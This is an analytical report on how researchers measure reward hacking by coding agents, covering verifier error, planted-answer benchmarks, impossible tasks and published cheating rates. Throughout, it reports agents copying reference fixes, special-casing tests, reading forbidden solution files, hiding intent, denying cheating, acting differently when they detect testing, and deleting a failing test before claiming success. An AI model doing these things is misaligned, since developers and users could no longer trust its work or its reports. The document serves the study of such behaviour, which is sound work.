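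The verifier with the missing rule scored work more than 0.3 below its true value but did no measurable harm. It still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO-style training relies on comparisons within a group. A large re-grading gap can therefore be harmless if the original verifier's error is similar across all the work it scores.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that verifiers that score too high are more dangerous than those that score too low. When the same amount of ranking error reached the model, they did 2.3 times as much damage, though that ratio is uncertain (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). Their explanation is that a verifier that scores too high rewards a bad habit the model can learn, whereas one that scores too low mostly wastes good examples. When the team repeated the work with different software, the sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten runs, but the damage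 was between 0.017 and 0.096 rather than about 0.22, and they couldn't explain the difference.

The table's results are also less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. The verifier that misread features at random left the model about as badly off as the sufficiency verifier did. The paper also cites a study on school arithmetic in which random false rejections did more harm than random false acceptances. The clearer difference is that a developer could see the noisy runs going poorly, because the verifier's own scores ended at about 0.5 and 0.35. The sufficiency verifier gave near-perfect scores to a model that had become worse.

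They advise leaning toward strictness when a choice is unavoidable. For code, this advice applies best to tests that are equally strict on every solution. A test that requires a function name the task doesn't state, like the one for Pylint, would train the agent to remember or look up the original fix.

### What developers have published about their own runs

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Microsoft training framework, lists four shortcuts a coding agent found during training. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 6,000 tasks from SWE-smith, a dataset made by putting bugs into real Python projects. The original working code is therefore available online. To get it, the agent searched the project's Git history for the reference fix, downloaded the source from GitHub with command-line tools, fetched it with the package installer pip, and wrote Python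 code to download it.

Copied code passes any fair test, so the original and re-graded rewards would rise together while the agent learned to look up answers. He and colleagues found the shortcuts by recording the rollouts and having AI agents search them for problems. They then disabled Git commands, hid the history and blocked network access except to approved services.

With those safeguards, training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%. Because the benchmark's tasks differ from the training tasks, the gain is reasonable evidence that the agent learned something general, though SWE-bench's tests have their own weaknesses. The paper's main text doesn't report how often any of the four shortcuts occurred or give a second score for the training rollouts, so it doesn't show how much of the reward came from copying before the team blocked the shortcuts.

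Anthropic describes its monitoring in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has separate sections on a review of training data and on the model's behavior in internal use. In internal use, fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. Re-grading would instead measure the share of rewarded training rollouts that hadn't done the task. Another Anthropic card lists monitoring of behavior during training separately from reward-hacking evaluations. This distinction is useful because testing a finished model, for instance on a task with no honest solution, doesn't measure what training rewarded.

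Digital Applied (2026), a company blog summarizing an Anthropic system card, reports that about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking showed hidden awareness of being graded. It describes 6% as "actively exploitative" but doesn't make clear whether that is 6% of all the episodes or of the 24%. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't measure how often graders accept errors, because a model can detect that it is being graded and still do the work properly.

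Developers keep some of the records that a re-grade would need. After several of its models reached real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments, for signs of internet access. It did not look for wrong work that had earned a reward. Re-grading would also require the final state of the code from each rollout, so that new tests could run on it.

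Developers' research papers cover the possible consequences of reward hacking more than its frequency. Khalifa and colleagues cite two. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. In work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, a model with access to its tests at first rewrote grading scripts openly. Under stronger training pressure, it hid its intentions in its reasoning and kept hacking at high rates. Because of this risk, METR praised OpenAI's decision not to train against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

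No frontier model developer appears to have published original and re-graded rewards for the same rollouts from its own coding runs. The clearest paired curves come from digit replacement, arithmetic puzzles, train puzzles and access policies, all with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. They show that reward can rise while real performance stalls or collapses, but not how often this happens when commercial coding agents are trained. A developer could start to measure this by saving a few hundred finished rollouts from the beginning, middle and end of a run, scoring them with tests not used in training, and publishing both pass rates.

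## When a gap can be attributed to shortcuts

Suppose a developer did publish both pass rates from its training runs, and the re-graded one was lower. People would probably describe the difference as reward hacking, and would often go on to describe the model as one that cheats. That description combines five claims:

1. The work was wrong.
2. It passed because of a weakness in the original verifier.
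3. The agent made use of that weakness.
4. The agent did so knowing that this was not the task.
5. The agent would do the same elsewhere.

If a fair second test fails a patch that the original tests passed, the patch is wrong and the original tests missed the fault. The gap between the two results doesn't show how the agent arrived at its patches, so it puts no limit on the shortcut rate. In the invented example with 160 passes and 30 reversals, anywhere from 0 to 160 of the passes could have used a shortcut.

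In the fourth claim, an agent counts as "knowing" if it used a method that its instructions ruled out or that its own reasoning had described as something other than the task. This standard doesn't require a view about machine minds.

### Four hard cases

The claims need separate evidence because a later one can be true when an earlier one is false.

| Case | Work was wrong | Tests were too weak | Agent exploited a weakness | Agent knew |
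|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix that misses an edge case | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Code that special-cases the visible inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, if it left comments or reasoning |
| Correct patch copied from the published fix | No | No | Yes, a leak in the environment | Depends on the rules it was given |
| Correct answer supplied by the developer's harness | No | No | Not by its own choice | Usually no |

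The 25 Django patches that mistakenly leave a numeric password unconverted belong in the first row. Agents on SWE-bench don't see the scoring tests, so a reversal there is weak evidence for the third claim.

When the shortcut is special-casing, reviewers can settle the third claim from the code alone. Nothing in the task explains why the divisor function in Khalifa and colleagues' study always returned 1, and the function's comment about overriding the implementation supports the fourth claim. Reviewers still have to compare the code with the task, because legitimate code often returns a fixed value for a particular input. For example, a recursive factorial function has to return 1 for 0.

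When an agent copies a fix, the first two claims don't hold, and the fourth may not either, as with the agent that came across the bluemonday fix while researching the bug.

The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts and runs its commands. Suppose a company's harness loads a file of project notes into every prompt, and an engineer has pasted the benchmark's expected answers into those notes. The model passes by using the answers it was given. Its score is worthless as a measure of skill, but the people who built the harness are at fault. Sealing the repository and the network wouldn't help, because the answers are already in the prompt. To find the problem, an auditor would have to read the model's full input as well as its actions, or run the same model in a different harness and see the score drop sharply.

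### How far a reversal raises the odds of a shortcut

An overturned pass may still be more likely than the average pass to have used a shortcut, and how much more likely depends on how often the stricter tests overturn honest work. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 passes used a shortcut, and the stricter tests overturn 80% of those and 15% of the honest passes. That makes 40 shortcuts and about 143 honest passes, so an overturned pass has a 22% chance of being a shortcut, up from 5% before re-grading. This is a good reason to read the overturned rollouts first, but most of them would be honest.

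For copied fixes the evidence runs the other way, and a reversal makes copying less likely.

### Tasks with no honest pass

Researchers can support the third claim much better by building tasks that an honest agent can't pass. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, does this with tests that contradict the specification. If a specification asks for the sum of two numbers and a test expects the sum plus one, a program that follows the specification fails. Any pass means the agent fitted its code to the tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents take shortcuts.

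In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on ImpossibleBench. The models hacked between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks. Anthropic also uses tests of this kind. Its November 2026 system card has a section on impossible tasks, next to one on reward hacking during training, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

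A pass on an impossible task doesn't show what the agent knew. In ordinary software work, the tests are sometimes more up to date than the specification, so an agent that notices a conflict may treat the tests as the real requirement. A pass is stronger evidence of a shortcut if the instructions tell the agent to follow the specification and report any contradiction.

On ordinary tasks, a pass doesn't prove that the agent took a shortcut, even if it was told to cheat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three models attempted 1,860 command-line tasks after being told to get past the verifier without doing the work. A model judge read the 4,848 rollouts that passed and classified 75% as hacks. In the rest, the agent had apparently solved the task. The audit found at least one working hack for 409 of the tasks (22%), which is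 evidence about the verifiers but doesn't show how often the models would cheat without being told to.

### Logging the use of planted answers

Another design uses tasks that can be solved honestly and records whether the agent takes a shortcut instead. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes the general method. The designer lists in advance which actions count as hacks, and a program wrapped around the task checks every action against that list, so nobody has to interpret the rollout afterwards.

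Roth and colleagues applied this method to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which agents carry out through a command line. To each task's file system, they added an `admin/` folder containing the reference solution and the scoring tests. File watchers recorded any read or write of those files. Five agents attempted every task under five versions of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the agent opened a planted file.

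| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended ways to solve it" | "There may be an information leak" | "Do not access solution or test files" | "Don't read `admin/`" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

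The column headings paraphrase the prompts. Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but can't list loopholes that nobody has found yet.

A flag proves only that the agent opened a planted file, not that it used the contents. A broad text search through the working directory would presumably trigger a flag too. The paper says a README in the folder indicates that agents should stay out, but the version it prints only explains what the files are for. Without a warning in the prompt, nothing explicitly forbade opening them. The first column is therefore weak evidence for the fourth claim, though it is good evidence of access.

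The later columns give more direct evidence on that claim. Under the general warning to avoid unintended solutions, four of the five models still opened the files in 12% to 25% of runs. Once the prompt named solution and test files, any access broke a plain instruction. That happened in six Gemini runs, three GLM runs and one Opus run. A model with no access in 88 runs could still have a true access rate of about 3%.

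The timing suggests that many agents came across the folder while exploring, rather than looking for it as a last resort. Under the general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. The paper bases this on 160 runs, although its results table lists only 113 flagged runs for that prompt. Gui's models, by contrast, usually searched after getting stuck. Agents in Roth and colleagues' study opened the files more often on harder tasks, so difficulty probably matters too.

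The watchers record only the planted hacks, so an agent that beats the verifier in some other way counts as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore call their rates a lower bound. They also didn't run the tasks without the folder, so the study doesn't show how many passes depended on it.

### BaitBench and the judge that had seen the scores

*BAITBENCH* puts the shortcut in the data instead of the file system. Agents build prediction models from tables of numbers and try to improve a public score. The benchmark has three kinds of task:

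- **Entity overlap.** Each row comes from some source, such as a device, and each source shifts the value to be predicted by a fixed amount that the other columns don't reveal. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can average a source's past values instead of learning the general pattern.
- **Near-duplicates.** Each row in the public test has near-copies in the training data with the same answer, which an agent can look up.
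- **No signal.** The labels are coin flips. No honest method can do better than 50% on new data.

The held-out data has new sources, no near-copies and fresh coin flips, so the shortcuts stop working. The researchers ran seven agents on 180 task variants each. Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then checked each submission for reward hacking and found it in 57.1% of their verdicts. The rate was 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the task with no signal.

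The runs labelled as hacks also had much larger gaps between public and held-out scores. On the coin-flip task, the median gap was 25 points for those runs and half a point for the others. This difference doesn't confirm that the judges found the real hacks, because they could see the held-out scores. Their instructions also told them to choose "reward hacking" if the submission showed the expected gap, whatever its code looked like. A judge that ignored the code and applied a cut-off to the gap would have produced the same pattern. The researchers call the comparison a coherence check, not independent validation.

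High agreement between the judges (93.6%) doesn't solve this problem, since judges that read the same scores will tend to agree. A better check would be to give one judge the code and the record of the run, with every held-out score removed, and then compare its verdicts with the gaps.

The circularity matters because an agent can produce a large gap by following BaitBench's instructions, which are to keep trying ideas while it has time and to keep any change that improves the public score. In the smallest version of the coin-flip task, the public test has 20 rows. If an agent tries 30 unrelated models that all guess at random, the best of them will score about 72% on the public test, on average, and about 50% on new data. Ordinary selection alone produces this 22-point gap. The judging rules still count it as hacking, since they cover "ordinary optimization" that ends up fitting the wrong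 measure.

The entity-overlap task, which had the highest rate, raises a similar doubt about the fourth claim. Averaging past values from the same device is sensible if future data will come from the same devices. The instructions also include a sample experiment log to show the format, and one entry, "try target mean by group", is more or less the shortcut. An agent that tried it could reasonably think it was doing the task.

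Half the runs therefore included a rule that warned against leakage, duplicates and entity overlap. The hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%, so a missing warning can't explain most of the hacking. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3, and four of the seven agents showed no significant change. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it barely changed the rate (55.6% without the request and 56.3% with it).

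About 70% of the runs in which the judges found no hacking also did at least slightly worse on the held-out data. A rule that treated every positive gap as hacking would have wrongly flagged most of these runs.

### Evidence of what the agent knew

An agent's written reasoning is often the best evidence for the fourth claim. GLM-5.2, whose prompt told it not to read the contents of `admin/`, noted that it had already run the solution script and wondered whether that counted as reading it. That is hard to explain as innocent confusion about the task. Claude Opus 5, with no warning in its prompt, read the planted tests, then told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Both runs have the same kind of flag in the log, but Claude Opus 5 did not try to pass off the answer it used as its own work.

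Finding that an agent was aware of a shortcut is weaker than finding that it knew the shortcut was illegitimate. *BAITBENCH* reports that six of its seven agents showed awareness in at least 88% of the runs that both judges called hacks, but this measure includes runs in which the agent merely named the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its hacking runs and submitted the result anyway. Only the runs in which an agent questioned the shortcut's validity support the fourth claim.

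Asking the agent afterwards is less reliable. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A Chinese account of the tests, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives attempted-cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried in 67 of 475 runs. It adds that reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal every case, and that AISI doesn't take cheating as proof of a humanlike intent to deceive. If an agent mentions a rule in its reasoning and then breaks it, that is strong evidence of a shortcut, but silence or a denial is only weak evidence against one.

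### Why a gap of zero doesn't clear a model

Two verifiers can miss the same wrong programs. Suppose the original tests miss one wrong program in ten. If the second suite has the same miss rate but unrelated weaknesses, it will catch 90% of the wrong programs that got through. If someone wrote it from the same examples, it may catch none, and then the gap will be zero however the agent behaved. The held-out tests that Gabor and colleagues used had this weakness.

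An agent can also produce correct work illegitimately, for example by copying the planted solution in Roth and colleagues' benchmark or by copying a published fix, as Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's audit. This doesn't show up in a gap, and neither do fruitless searches like those of Gui's models. In all these cases, the evidence has to come from the record of the run.

### What a smaller gap can mean

When the gap shrinks after a developer changes the model, the new model may be taking fewer shortcuts, or it may just be better at the work. Suppose a model cheats on half of the tasks it can't solve and the second verifier catches every case. If it solves 60% of tasks honestly, it cheats on 20% and the gap is 20 points. A stronger successor that solves 90% honestly and still cheats on half of the rest will have a gap of only 5 points. Impossible tasks are useful for telling these explanations apart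 because greater skill doesn't help an honest agent pass them.

Changes to the prompt raise the same question. A stricter instruction may stop the agent from cheating, or it may only rule out the method the researchers can detect.

The third possibility is that the shortcuts are harder to see. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted temptation, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 at first seemed so honest that the few runs marked as cheating looked like grader errors. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. peralice did the work in a couple of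 days and calls it very tentative.

Anthropic's own measurements make the result more plausible. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made. (Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model.) The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no information about how this awareness affected those choices. A model that notices a test could behave better, or it could become more suspicious and less useful, and the percentages would include both cases.

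A developer can check whether an agent hides shortcuts when it detects a test by running the same tasks with and without signs of testing. If the shortcut rate stays low in both cases, hiding is a less likely explanation for the low rate. Graders should also read the submitted code rather than rely on the agent's description of it.

### The December 2026 cheating rates

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than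 Rivals*).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven lowest places. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, but small differences near the top mean little. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%.

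These rates measure observed behavior rather than re-grading gaps, so they are direct evidence on the third claim. They also cover conduct that no stricter test suite would check for. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. Gray Swan funds the public tests under a conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

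The fall in the cheating rate on Gray Swan's scenarios, from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, is probably a real change on those scenarios. It could reflect training against cheating, greater skill, or a better sense of when a scenario is a test. peralice's results give some reason to worry about test recognition in Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on peralice's tasks, while their rates were level in Gray Swan's results. Neither peralice nor cheema studied Gray Swan's scenarios, so any effect of test recognition on the 4.1% is unknown.

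### From one test to other settings

Some of the coverage also made the fifth claim. TechRadar's headline, in Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating signals worse trouble where the stakes are higher. That may be right, but a model's cheating rate on one benchmark is a poor guide even to its rate on another. When Roth and colleagues ran both benchmarks, the four models that hacked at least 78% of the impossible tasks hacked at most 2% of EvilGenie's problems. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but hacked the fewest impossible tasks.

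Training experiments have produced mixed results on how readily hacking spreads to new situations. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning, hacking spread from one problem to another much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on mild hacks led to hacking even when it required serious harm and evading oversight, and suggests that awareness of being tested may have contributed. So the fifth claim can be true, but it has to be shown for the model in question.

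The most direct evidence comes from Zhang (2026), *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent converting a project's integration tests deleted one it couldn't get to pass, then reported the tests as converted.
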